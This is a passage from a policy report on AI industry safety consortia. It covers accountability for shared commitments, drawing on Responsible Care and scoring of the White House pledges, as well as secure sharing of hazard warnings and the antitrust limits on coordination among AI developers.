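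Giving them that authority may make the text less legitimate. Simcoe argues that accredited standards bodies get much of their legitimacy from open participation and consensus, while small consortia often rely on having important companies as members. Compaq, Intel, IBM and Microsoft backed USB, the standard for connecting devices to computers, from the beginning, so anyone deciding whether to adopt it could see that many computers would support it. The Code's chairs had neither kind of support and relied on their own reputations and the law behind the text. Civil society groups that took part complained that developers had separate workshops with the chairs, and organisations representing authors and artists rejected the final text over copyright.

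Technical quality may suffer too. Several members of JTC 21 warned that the shortcuts of October 2025 could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences, according to the law firm CMS. For example, under the rule on late comments, a mistake found during the public enquiry can stay in the published standard until the next version if the draft skips the formal vote. The Commission is supposed to catch such problems by checking each draft before the enquiry and again before listing the standard, but it may miss a fault that only an engineer in the industry would notice.

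A large committee doesn't guarantee quality or legitimacy either. When the Commission reviewed all of JTC 21's drafts for the Act in February 2025, more than three and a half years after the committee began, it still found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public couldn't find out whom the experts worked for. The Commission replied that it didn't have this information, but cited a survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee. Both sides could be right, because a company that pays several people to work on standards full-time can have more influence than a larger number of volunteers.

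The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration by the Commission, but she still wanted the process to be more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Publishing the names and employers of a standard's writers would be easier with a drafting group of ten than with a committee of 200, so a small group could be more accountable in this respect.

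Four cases can't show how much the drafting method mattered. A law with a fixed date backed the Code, AILuminate required no company to change a product, and Do Not Track threatened an industry's income. Any of these could matter more than who wrote the text. JTC 21 may soon allow a better comparison, between the six drafts that went to the small group and those that stayed with the full working groups. That comparison won't be entirely fair either, because the boards chose the six for being late, and those drafts may have been late because they were the hardest to write.

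## Who answers for a promise that many companies have made?

A company that breaks its own promise can expect customers and regulators to blame it. But when 100 companies have signed the same promise, outsiders may know the group's name but not which members keep their word. Some of the ways members escape responsibility get worse as a group grows, while others appear in any group that doesn't check its members. The longest record comes from the chemical industry, where economists have repeatedly compared members of a safety programme with other companies.

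### How members escape blame

A shared good reputation can protect companies that don't deserve it. Suppose an accident does $100 million of damage to a group's reputation and the public blames every member equally. The company at fault bears $20 million of the damage in a group of five but only $1 million in a group of 100, so it has less reason to prevent the accident in the larger group. Size makes this problem worse only while outsiders can't tell the members apart. If they can, the company at fault bears the whole loss whatever the group's size. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, calls an industry's shared reputation a "reputation commons", because members can overuse it as farmers can overgraze a common pasture.

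Economists use the term adverse selection for arrangements that attract the participants most likely to harm them. A company with a poor safety record gains more from a respectable label than a company with a good record, so it has more reason to join. This can happen in a consortium of any size if it admits companies without checking them. Growth can contribute, because a consortium in a hurry to recruit may lower its entry requirements, and staying out starts to look suspicious once most of an industry belongs.

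Members may also leave the policing to each other. A company that investigates a rival's safety record uses its own staff time and antagonizes the rival, while every member shares the benefit. This is Olson's free-riding problem again, and it gets worse as the consortium grows unless the members pay someone else to do the checking.

A simple model shows how much checking a consortium needs. Suppose it audits $k$ of its $n$ members at random each year and expels any that it catches breaking the rules. If membership is worth $V$ to a company and breaking the rules saves it $g$, the company obeys when

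$$\frac{k}{n}V > g$$

If membership is worth $1 million and cheating saves $100,000, a consortium of 100 needs more than ten audits a year to deter cheating. A consortium of 1,000 needs more than 100, but it also has ten times as many members to pay for them. Growth weakens deterrence only if the audit budget doesn't keep up. If a consortium never expels anyone and nobody outside learns the audit results, cheats lose nothing, even if it audits every member every year.

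### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry created its Responsible Care programme in October 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's trade association, now the American Chemistry Council, made the programme a condition of membership. It had ten guiding principles and six codes, which together contained more than 100 management practices.

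The codes required companies to have certain procedures but didn't set results for them to achieve. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without giving an amount. King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* points out that a company could have met this requirement by using less paper in its offices. Members assessed their own progress every year, and their chief executives signed the results. One board member called the association's approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could revoke a company's membership but had never done so.

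In a study published in 2000, King and Lenox tested whether the programme worked anyway. American factories must report their releases of toxic chemicals to the Environmental Protection Agency, so the researchers could follow 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. About 1,500 firms owned these facilities, and 130 of the firms belonged to Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. The members were mostly large and owned about a third of the facilities.

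A pound of one chemical can do far more harm than a pound of another, so King and Lenox weighted each release by its toxicity. The weight was 1 divided by the number of pounds a company could spill before it had to notify the authorities. That limit was one pound for a highly toxic chemical such as arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so 5,000 pounds of the alcohol counted the same as one pound of arsenic. King and Lenox then estimated what a facility of a given size and line of business would normally emit, and measured how far each facility was above or below that level. This let them compare a small paint factory with a large fertiliser plant.

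Their test of the programme was a regression of the form

$$\text{improvement} = \delta R + \beta' x + \varepsilon$$

in which $R$ is 1 for a member of Responsible Care and 0 for anyone else, and $x$ contains other influences such as size and past emissions. A positive $\delta$ would mean that members improved faster than similar non-members. The estimate was negative and statistically significant: members improved more slowly.

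That finding is less secure than it sounds, because the effect was no longer significant when King and Lenox gave each facility or firm its own baseline to allow for lasting differences that their data didn't capture. However, this version relies on the few companies that joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members. The safest conclusion is that the study found no sign of the benefit that the programme promised. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but non-members began improving faster after 1990 and members didn't. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it, as one would expect if membership protected companies from criticism.

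In 1990 the members were also dirtier than other firms in the same lines of business, which looks like adverse selection. It may not be purely that, though, because the association imposed Responsible Care on its existing members, and many of them had probably joined for its lobbying, well before there was a safety label that could cover for a poor record. Growth does not seem to have made the selection worse. King and Lenox found little evidence that the firms that joined after 1990 differed from those already in the association, although a few dozen newcomers are too few to rule out a modest difference.

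### More pollution, fewer accidents

Companies choose whether to join a programme like this, so comparing members with non-members can mislead. Members may do badly because the programme is weak or because they had the hardest pollution to reduce. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to separate these explanations. They also distrusted the figures that King and Lenox had used to track changes in production, because a plant whose output had fallen to 0.8 times its previous level might report the ratio as 0.8, 8 or 80.

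They looked for something that would push a company towards joining without directly changing emissions at the plant in question, and used conditions at the company's other plants. If local politics force Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but emissions at its Louisiana plant shouldn't change as a direct result. The method assumes that Dow doesn't apply what it learned in New Jersey to Louisiana. Some companies surely do this, though the researchers' statistical checks supported the assumption.

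Their final estimate, from 2013, covers 3,278 plants between 1988 and 2001. Membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by an average of 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase was equivalent to losing more than three years' progress. This is a stronger result than King and Lenox's, since it suggests that joining made companies pollute more. Economists call this moral hazard, meaning that a company takes less care once something protects it from the consequences.

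The same two researchers got a very different result for accidents. In their main estimate, membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69%. A second method, which matched members with similar non-members, gave a reduction of only 0.66 accidents per 100 plants. Both estimates show fewer accidents, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. One possible explanation is that an explosion is hard to hide and expensive for the plant's owner, whereas few people notice if emissions fall more slowly than they should. The programme may have worked better where the individual company already had to answer for the outcome.

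### Expelling members

Responsible Care had no history of expulsions, but some other industries' programmes did. Lenox summarises a study in which he and Jennifer Nash examined four such programmes, using data on more than 4,000 American firms in chemicals, textiles, and pulp and paper. In at least one programme the more polluting firms tended to join, which is adverse selection, and in another the cleaner ones did. The programmes that avoided adverse selection had a history of expelling members that broke the rules. Four programmes are too few to establish that expulsion made the difference, and Lenox presents this explanation as speculation. It is plausible, because a company that expects to fail an inspection has little reason to pay dues to a body that will expel it.

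The chemical distributors, who store and deliver what the manufacturers make, had one of the stricter programmes. According to Nash, in *Industry Codes of Practice*, their association ended three companies' memberships in 1995 because they refused to send their environmental policies to an outside reviewer. It ended nine more after voting in 1998 to require on-site audits. All 12 companies had refused to let someone check them. A refusal is much easier to prove than poor risk management, and it leaves competitors less room for argument.

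The distributors also had a good reason to accept audits. Chemical manufacturers were already inspecting them, each with its own procedure, and a single audit would save them trouble. In the model's terms, membership was worth a lot, so the threat of losing it had some force. An association that mainly lobbies the government has a weaker threat, because a company can benefit from its lobbying without belonging.

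A body's count of expulsions can leave out members that resigned under pressure. In 1996, Responsible Care's managers began giving a board committee the names of members that were falling behind, and some reportedly resigned as a result. The association could still say that it had expelled nobody. In 2000 it decided to rank all 191 members on some aspects of their performance, but only the members would see the ranking. The distributors' association also kept the names of its 12 expelled companies private, so customers who knew the number couldn't tell which companies to avoid.

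Antitrust law limits the use of harsher penalties. Lenox notes that American companies may not organise a boycott of a competitor, and that fines would probably worry the authorities as well. A company can also avoid any penalty by leaving the consortium first.

### Certification from 2005

From 2005, Responsible Care required every member to hire an accredited outside auditor to inspect its headquarters and some of its plants, and to renew its certificate every three years. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that his research with Lenox had a direct role in the programme's reform.

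Two later studies found no significant effect. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna (2019), in *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, compared members' emissions with those of other chemical plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010. They found that certification had no statistically discernible effect on average. Li, Khanna and Vidovic (2018), in *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, used the same approach with 1,136 facilities and found no significant change in the likelihood or severity of accidents.

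This may be because the auditors certified only that a company had a system for setting and reviewing environmental goals, which it could have even if its goals were very modest. Also, by 2002 the law required members and non-members alike to do most of what an auditor might have found missing. *Third Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado, 2013), an early draft of the emissions study, cites an estimate that laws and regulations covered 13% of the programme's original activities in 1988 and 75% by 2002.

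The programme is still running. The American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Environmental Performance By The Numbers* (2025) reports that nearly 1,200 facilities undergo outside audits and that members have cut hazardous air pollutants by 6% since 2017. Without figures for comparable non-members, we cannot tell how much of that cut the programme caused.

### Scoring the White House commitments

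AI companies have no equivalent of the toxic release reports, so anyone who wants to check their promises has to start with what they choose to publish. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this public information to check eight commitments that the Biden administration obtained from 2023 onwards. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and report publicly on what their models can and can't do safely.

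The researchers broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme for detecting insider threats. Two of the researchers independently scored all 16 companies on every indicator, using only documents the companies had released by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores and settled the other 117 in discussion with their co-authors. They disagreed largely because the commitments were vaguely worded. For example, it is hard to say when a company has done enough to "advance privacy".

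| Companies | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Joined in July 2023 | 7 | 69.0% |
| Joined in September 2023 | 8 | 44.6% |
| Joined in July 2024 (Apple) | 1 | 13.3% |
| All signatories | 16 | 53.3% |
| Members of the Frontier Model Forum | 6 | 74.4% |
| Not members of the Forum | 10 | 40.7% |

OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3%, and Apple lowest. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting their model weights. A zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so some of these companies may have good security that they prefer not to describe.

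The averages fall with each new group of signatories, but this doesn't show that a growing list made companies less careful. The researchers scored all the companies at the same time, after the list had grown. To show that growth did harm, they would need scores for the first seven companies from before the others joined, and nobody has those. The overall average would have dropped from 69% to 53% even if no company had changed its behaviour, because the companies that joined had lower scores.

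Differences between the companies are a better explanation. Six of the first seven signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, and they have the six highest scores. The seventh, Inflection, signed the same day but scored 36.7%, below the average for the September group, so signing early evidently didn't make a company diligent. Time to prepare doesn't explain much either, because the first two groups both had more than 15 months, though Apple had only about five.

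The commitments also suited some companies better than others. The July text applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, which mattered mostly to frontier developers. For the September signatories, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the company's own best. Several of these newcomers mostly didn't develop models, so parts of the text, such as the promise to protect model weights, still barely applied to them. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated images and sound, but some of them got those marks because they made no models that generate either.

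One indicator shows how joining a large consortium can take the place of action. The companies had promised to establish or join a forum for sharing information, and all 16 met that promise by belonging to what is now the NIST AI Consortium. Wang and colleagues then checked whether each company's forum shared information about risks. They had no clear evidence that the NIST consortium did, and only seven companies earned that point, mostly through the much smaller Frontier Model Forum.

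### Seoul and the election accord

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit of May 2024 are easier to check, because each signatory's framework was due by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. METR, a non-profit that works on testing AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks how many companies have published one. By December 2025, ten months after the deadline, four more companies had joined the original 16, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies (December 2025 Update)* (2025) found that 12 companies had published a framework.

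The first frameworks date from September 2023, so some companies had promised to do what they or their rivals were already doing. Others published in the week of the Paris summit, which suggests the deadline had some effect. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* names six signatories without a framework: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on devices.

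All six members of the Frontier Model Forum had published frameworks, so here too the kind of company seems to matter more than the number of companies. A company that hasn't published one may still take precautions. Mistral, for instance, signed the EU's Code of Practice, under which developers produce their own risk frameworks. And a published framework may be weak. Yoshua Bengio welcomed the companies' promise to halt models that pose extreme risks but said that regulation would have to accompany it, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

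Even with twenty companies, anyone can see in a few minutes which of them missed the deadline, because each owed one document by one date. The accord on election deepfakes that 20 technology companies signed in Munich in February 2024 is much harder to check, because they promised to work against deceptive AI-generated content in that year's elections. A fake recording of a candidate may pass through a company that makes the voice generator, another that runs the social network and a third that supplies the detection software. Each can blame the other two if the recording reaches millions of voters, and if no such recording spreads, none can prove that it deserves the credit. A more useful accord would have listed separate duties for companies that make generators and those that run platforms. Wang and colleagues recommend the same for the White House commitments, in which companies with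 quite different roles made the same promises.

### What publication and audits cost

If results are published for each company, a company at fault can no longer spread the damage across everyone who shares the group's name. In the example of the $100 million accident, it would bear the full $100 million instead of $1 million, however many members the group has. Journalists, customers and researchers could also do some of the policing without the members' help, which leaves less for the members to do. Wang and colleagues suggest that companies report, within six months of signing, what they have done about each commitment.

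A company that discloses alone takes a risk. Lenox observes that campaigners may attack the companies that disclose the most, because those companies give them the most to criticise. A consortium can solve this by making all its members publish at once, which a single responsible company can't do. Some details should still stay private, since a full account of how a developer guards its model weights would help a thief.

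The work of scoring grows in proportion to membership. Scoring 16 companies on 30 indicators, with two scorers, required 960 initial judgements. Scoring the 190 entries on NIST's list the same way would require 11,400. Scores based on documents also reward companies for writing them, and large companies have more people to do that.

Outside auditors can check more than a company's documents if their contract lets them. Responsible Care's experience suggests that they should test results as well as procedures. For an AI developer, this could mean checking whether an employee without permission can copy the model weights, not just whether the company has a policy against it. Similarly, the chemical distributors' standard audit might confirm that a company had written instructions for unloading dangerous chemicals from a truck, while an additional inspection described how its staff unloaded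 them in practice.

A group of 18 chemical manufacturers paid for those additional inspections because they wanted to know whether a distributor was a safe business partner. This avoided a common weakness of audits, in which the company under inspection chooses and pays the inspector. The manufacturers could also read the reports, whereas in the standard audits of both chemical programmes the report belonged to the inspected company, which could keep it private. Business customers could likewise pay for inspections of AI developers, although a customer that depends on one developer's model may not want to hear bad news about it.

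An audit can even help a company avoid blame. King and Lenox note that after an accident a company can point to its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice, and a certificate from an independent auditor would make that defence more persuasive. The certificate needs to list what the auditor tested and which tests the company failed, or it will just give members another good reputation to share.

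Expulsion, however, leaves the worst performer outside the rules. This mattered little to the distributors, who had plenty of other members. An AI consortium that expelled a frontier developer would no longer be able to monitor some of the world's most capable models, and the developer would go on training them. American nuclear operators could avoid this problem because their association could report a failing plant to a government regulator with the power to shut it down. An AI consortium without such a regulator may do better to keep the worst performer as a member and publish that company's results.

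## Can many competitors share warnings about dangers?

Publishing results works for many safety promises, but some findings are too dangerous to publish. A developer that discovers how to make its model help with a biological weapon should warn other developers, because the same trick may work on their models. Publishing the trick would also reveal it to anyone who wants such a weapon, so the warning has to go to a limited group. Hundreds of companies can share warnings that follow a narrow, standard format or pass through a central office, but the details of an unfixed flaw are safer with a few. Antitrust law is also a concern, but the legal risk depends more on what the companies agree to do and how much of the market they control than on how many take part.

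### The chance of a leak

Each extra member may spot a danger that the others have missed, but it is also another place from which a secret can leak. If each of $n$ members has a probability $p$ of leaking in a given year, and leaks are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ = 1%, the chance that at least one member leaks is 6% for six members and 85% for 190, the number on NIST's list. To bring the chance for 190 members down to 6%, each would have to be about 32 times less likely to leak.

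The benefit of extra members follows a similar curve but flattens sooner. Suppose one serious threat appears each year and each member has a 10% chance of noticing it. The chance that at least one member notices is 47% with six members, 93% with 25 and almost 100% with 190. If a leak does as much harm as noticing the threat does good, the best size is 25 members. If a leak does five times as much harm, the best size is eight, and if it does only a tenth as much, it is 49. These figures are invented, but they show why a consortium might want a smaller group for information that would do more harm if leaked.

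This model leaves out several things. Members differ in how careful they are, so one careless company may be a greater risk than 50 careful ones. Leaks aren't always independent, since a thief who breaks into a shared database gets everyone's warnings at once. A consortium can also send each warning only to the members that need it, and a leak does less harm once developers have fixed the flaw.

The model's most serious omission is that it treats the amount of sharing as fixed. A company that expects a leak will keep its best information to itself, so a large group might have few leaks because nobody tells it anything sensitive. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* similarly says that sharing quickly loses its value if companies fear it will bring penalties, lawsuits or a competitive disadvantage. The Forum also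 warns against sending members too many messages of little value. If every member sent two warnings a week to all the others, each would receive ten a week in a group of six and 378 in a group of 190.

### What six frontier developers share

The Frontier Model Forum announced its information-sharing agreement on 28 March 2025, after about a year of work with its members' experts and lawyers. The agreement covers jailbreaks, attempted break-ins, help with weapons or cyberattacks, weaknesses created by tampering with training data, and models' ability to act autonomously, according to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. It is voluntary, so a member can keep a discovery to itself. Only members receive the information, and they may use it only for listed safety and security purposes. For example, a company could use a rival's collection of jailbreaks to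 train its own model to resist them, but not to make the model better at selling software. The Forum has legal and technical arrangements to protect trade secrets and comply with antitrust law. It has not published the agreement itself.

In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum reported that its members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They had also used the exchange to develop guidance on biology and cybersecurity prompts that can serve harmless or harmful purposes. In May the Forum said the sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at member companies.

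Outsiders can't check much of this. The Forum gave no count of warnings and no example of a flaw that one company fixed because another had reported it. A single member could be supplying nearly all the information. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of an outside assessment of AI companies, called it unclear how the exchange is implemented and used. Felstead's *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) likewise found very few public details about how it works. Some secrecy is unavoidable, but the Forum could publish the number of warnings, the number of members who contributed and the time fixes took, and none of this would help an attacker.

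The exchange also covers commercial threats. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (April 2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum about adversarial distillation, in which a competitor violates their terms of service by training its own model on their models' outputs. This is partly a safety problem, because a copied model may lack the original's safeguards, but it also threatens the companies' income. They may cooperate more readily on a shared threat like this than on a flaw that would embarrass only one of them.

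The Forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, beginning with other frontier developers. In the simple model where each company has a 1% chance of leaking, adding two recipients would raise the total chance of a leak from 6% to 8%. That added risk seems modest if the newcomers train powerful models, because they could then fix the same flaws.

### Fingerprints of terrorist material

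The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism can share warnings more widely because its members don't need to exchange the dangerous material itself. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded it in 2017, and it has grown to more than 30 companies.

When a member finds a terrorist video, its software computes a hash, a short string of characters that works like a fingerprint. The member adds the hash to a shared database with a label for the type of content. Other members hash their own users' uploads and look for matches. Each company decides under its own rules whether to remove a matching item. Members don't have to tell each other who posted the video, and a new member needs little more than compatible software.

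Someone who stole the database couldn't easily recreate the videos from it. The main danger would be that terrorists could check whether a video was on the list and edit it until it no longer matched. People already crop or re-record videos to avoid a match. After a gunman livestreamed his attack on two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019, members added fingerprints for more than 800 visually distinct versions of the video.

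AI developers can copy only part of this system. To find out whether a jailbreak works on its own model, a company needs the actual jailbreak, and a small change in wording can defeat a search for exact matches. But developers could share some facts, such as the internet addresses an attacker uses, in a standard form. Using the Frontier Model Forum's new rating scale, they could also tell hundreds of companies that someone had found a severe jailbreak, while giving the prompt to only a few.

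The counter-terrorism forum is also often criticized for its secrecy. Outside researchers can't freely inspect the material behind the hashes, so they can't tell how often members mislabel it. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek argued in *The Rise of Content Cartels* (2020) that cooperation between platforms can spread one company's mistake to the others and make it harder to know who is responsible. Human rights groups also worry about losing videos that could be evidence of war crimes. A wrong label does more harm as membership grows, since it may remove a video from 30 platforms instead of one. If AI developers shared lists of suspicious users, a biologist whom one company had wrongly flagged could lose access to every leading model.

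### A central office for 3,200 firms

Many companies can also share warnings through a central office. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for American brokerage firms, has more than 3,200 members. It launched its Financial Intelligence Fusion Center on 31 March 2026, after a pilot that began in 2025. Orrick's *FINRA launches financial fraud and cybersecurity intelligence-sharing hub* (2026) describes the center as a secure portal that firms can choose to join. Staff collect and analyse reports of fraud and cyberattacks, then pass warnings to the firms. A FINRA official said speed matters because when one firm gets hit, others are usually next.

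With this design, a firm has to trust only one recipient, the central office, with the full details. Its staff can combine duplicate reports, remove the victim's name and send other firms only what they need to protect themselves. This avoids most of the noise and many of the places where a secret could leak, although a break-in at the central office could expose a great deal of confidential information.

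FINRA also disciplines its members, so a firm may hesitate to report an attack that exposed its own poor security. The Frontier Model Forum warns AI companies about the same problem and recommends keeping voluntary warnings separate from compulsory incident reports. An AI consortium might therefore want a secretariat that can receive warnings but has no power to fine the companies that send them.

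### What belongs in a large group?

Companies can share many safety practices widely without revealing anything dangerous. How many companies should see a piece of information depends partly on whether it would help an attacker and whether it would help a rival build a more capable model.

| Practice | Suitable for a large industry body | Better kept to a small group |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks and division of duties | Almost all of the methods | Who has access to a particular system |
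| Risk assessments and outside audits | Methods and terms for auditors | Flaws that the developer hasn't fixed |
| Red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find weaknesses | Methods, staffing and general lessons | Attacks that still work |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | General design and standards | Questions or results that reveal a dangerous method |
| Alignment research, on making models do what their developers intend | Findings that add little capability | Techniques that also make models much more capable |
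| Cybersecurity | General standards | Details of a company's own defences |
| Incident reports | The type of failure and the fix | Instructions for repeating it before others have fixed it |

Incident reports are the hardest to classify because one report can contain both a general lesson and a usable attack. Security companies often publish general advice and share technical details only with closed groups.

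Sharing warnings sometimes takes only two companies. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran its own internal safety tests on the other's models. Each could learn from a rival's methods without giving its test questions to a hundred companies. Felstead points out that they tested only models that were already public, so the tests could not catch a problem before users had access.

### What competitors may agree on

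AI companies often say that antitrust law deters them from cooperating on safety. According to Just Security, the law isn't clear enough for in-house lawyers to let researchers contact counterparts at other companies about security problems. Start-ups may find such contact even harder to approve because they have fewer resources for legal reviews. A consortium with many small members could therefore receive very few warnings from them.

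The most relevant American law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Felstead explains that courts judge such agreements in two ways. Agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output are usually illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without asking whether the companies had a good reason. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

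Companies that warn each other about a jailbreak or write a shared test can still each decide what to sell and when. A court would probably judge this cooperation under the rule of reason and might well approve it. The antitrust risk rises if the companies also exchange planned prices or release dates, which could help them avoid competing.

An agreement to delay releases is much riskier because it looks like a restriction on output. Felstead examines four schemes that Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed for pausing development after a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

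| How the pause works | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because the developers have no agreement |
| Developers sign a contract to pause if any of their models fails | High, because a court may treat the contract as illegal *per se* |
| Each developer promises the same auditor that it will pause if any developer's model fails | Uncertain, though an independent auditor and objective tests would help the developers' defence |
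| A law requires the pause | None from obeying the law |

A good safety reason might not make a private agreement legal under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had banned competitive bidding, arguing that cheap engineering could endanger the public. One expert in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) argued that this decision may stop courts from weighing safety benefits against lost competition. Another pointed out that industries have often used safety as a pretext for standards that harmed competition.

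Even talking about slowing AI development can lead to a lawsuit. On 18 September 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action in California against Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers* (2026). The users allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of subscriptions. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the users built their complaint from public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company wouldn't wait for one.

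Saying that an agreement would need a waiver doesn't prove that anyone made an agreement, so the users will need stronger evidence if the case goes to trial. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they don't object to the companies asking the government for regulation. A company that wants every developer to slow down can therefore lobby for a law much more safely than it can negotiate with its rivals.

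### Exemptions and guidance

Felstead first proposes expanding the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993. The act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it lets companies limit their potential damages by registering a project. A successful antitrust plaintiff normally receives three times its loss, so $100 million of harm leads to a payment of $300 million, but the payment would be only $100 million for a registered project. The act doesn't protect agreements that restrict output, and Felstead suggests a narrow exception for pauses that have specific safety triggers, a time limit and a transparent review process.

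For warnings, he favours an exemption like the one in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which lets companies exchange information about cyber threats without breaking antitrust law. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar exemption for risks from frontier models. Such protection may not be permanent. In 2025 the financial, energy and technology industries asked Congress to renew the cybersecurity law before it expired that September, according to SIFMA's *America's Critical Infrastructure Sectors Urge Congress to Reauthorize Cybersecurity Information-Sharing Law* (2025).

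The third option is guidance from the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). They could issue new guidelines, or the Department could review a particular plan and say whether it expects to challenge that plan. Guidance is quicker than legislation, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers from suing.

The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. They began asking for comments on a replacement in early 2026 (DLA Piper, 2026) and accepted them until 21 May, according to the law firm Williams Mullen. In November most of the Chamber's experts still opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance.

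Part of the opposition comes from how much the companies requested. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that they sought a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. "Moat-digging" implies that the leaders want protection from competitors. According to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*, FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and permission to limit development together. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse.

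These objections are much weaker against an exemption for warnings alone, because telling a small competitor about a dangerous flaw doesn't keep it out of the market. The companies may not need an exemption anyway. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law gives them more room for joint safety work than the debate over a waiver suggests. Clear guidance on warnings would be easier to write, and probably easier to get, than permission for a joint slowdown.

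### The advertisers' alliance

A lawsuit can end a consortium even if the consortium does well in court, as happened with the Global Alliance for Responsible Media. The World Federation of Advertisers, a trade body, set up the Alliance in 2019 to help companies keep their advertisements away from harmful content. Its members developed common standards for describing such content.

Elon Musk's company X sued the Federation and several large advertisers in August 2024, accusing them of using the standards to organise an illegal boycott that had cost the company billions of dollars in revenue. The Federation closed the Alliance within days, saying that the allegations had drained its resources. X continued the case and added more companies to it in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Judge throws out Musk's advertising boycott lawsuit against X's former sponsors*.

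The advertisers replied that the standards were voluntary and had never required a boycott, as MediaPost's *WFA, Advertisers Press Judge To Throw Out Musk 'Boycott' Suit* reports. Judge Jane Boyle dismissed the case on 26 March 2026. Reuters' *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott* (2026) reports that she found X had failed to show any harm under antitrust law. According to the American Antitrust Institute, she also found that X had not adequately alleged harm to competition.

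The advertisers won in court 19 months after the Alliance had shut down, too late to save it. X appealed, and the Federation has since settled. The Federation promised not to bring back the Alliance or start anything similar, according to Engadget's *X and an advertising trade group settle a legal dispute*.

Frontier developers can afford a longer legal fight, and exchanging warnings is quite different from withdrawing advertising. But a safety consortium could face a similar accusation if its members all refused to sell computing power to a developer that had failed their tests. A consortium with little money might close before a judge decided whether the accusation was true.

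### Many members or a large share of the market?

If an agreement is illegal *per se*, neither the number of companies nor their market share matters much. Two small companies that fix prices break the law just as 200 would. Under the rule of reason, market power usually matters more than the number of companies, because companies with a small market share can't do much harm to competition while their customers have other suppliers.

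The agencies' old guidelines followed this reasoning. They included a "safety zone" in which the agencies would presume a collaboration lawful if the participants' combined market share was no more than 20%. Joint research could also qualify if at least three other independent research efforts were close substitutes. A consortium of 100 companies with 0.1% of the market each would have a combined share of 10% and qualify under the first rule, whereas two companies with 15% each would not. Felstead expects that these limits wouldn't help frontier developers. The Frontier Model Forum, with six members, may therefore run a greater antitrust risk than a much larger group of small companies.

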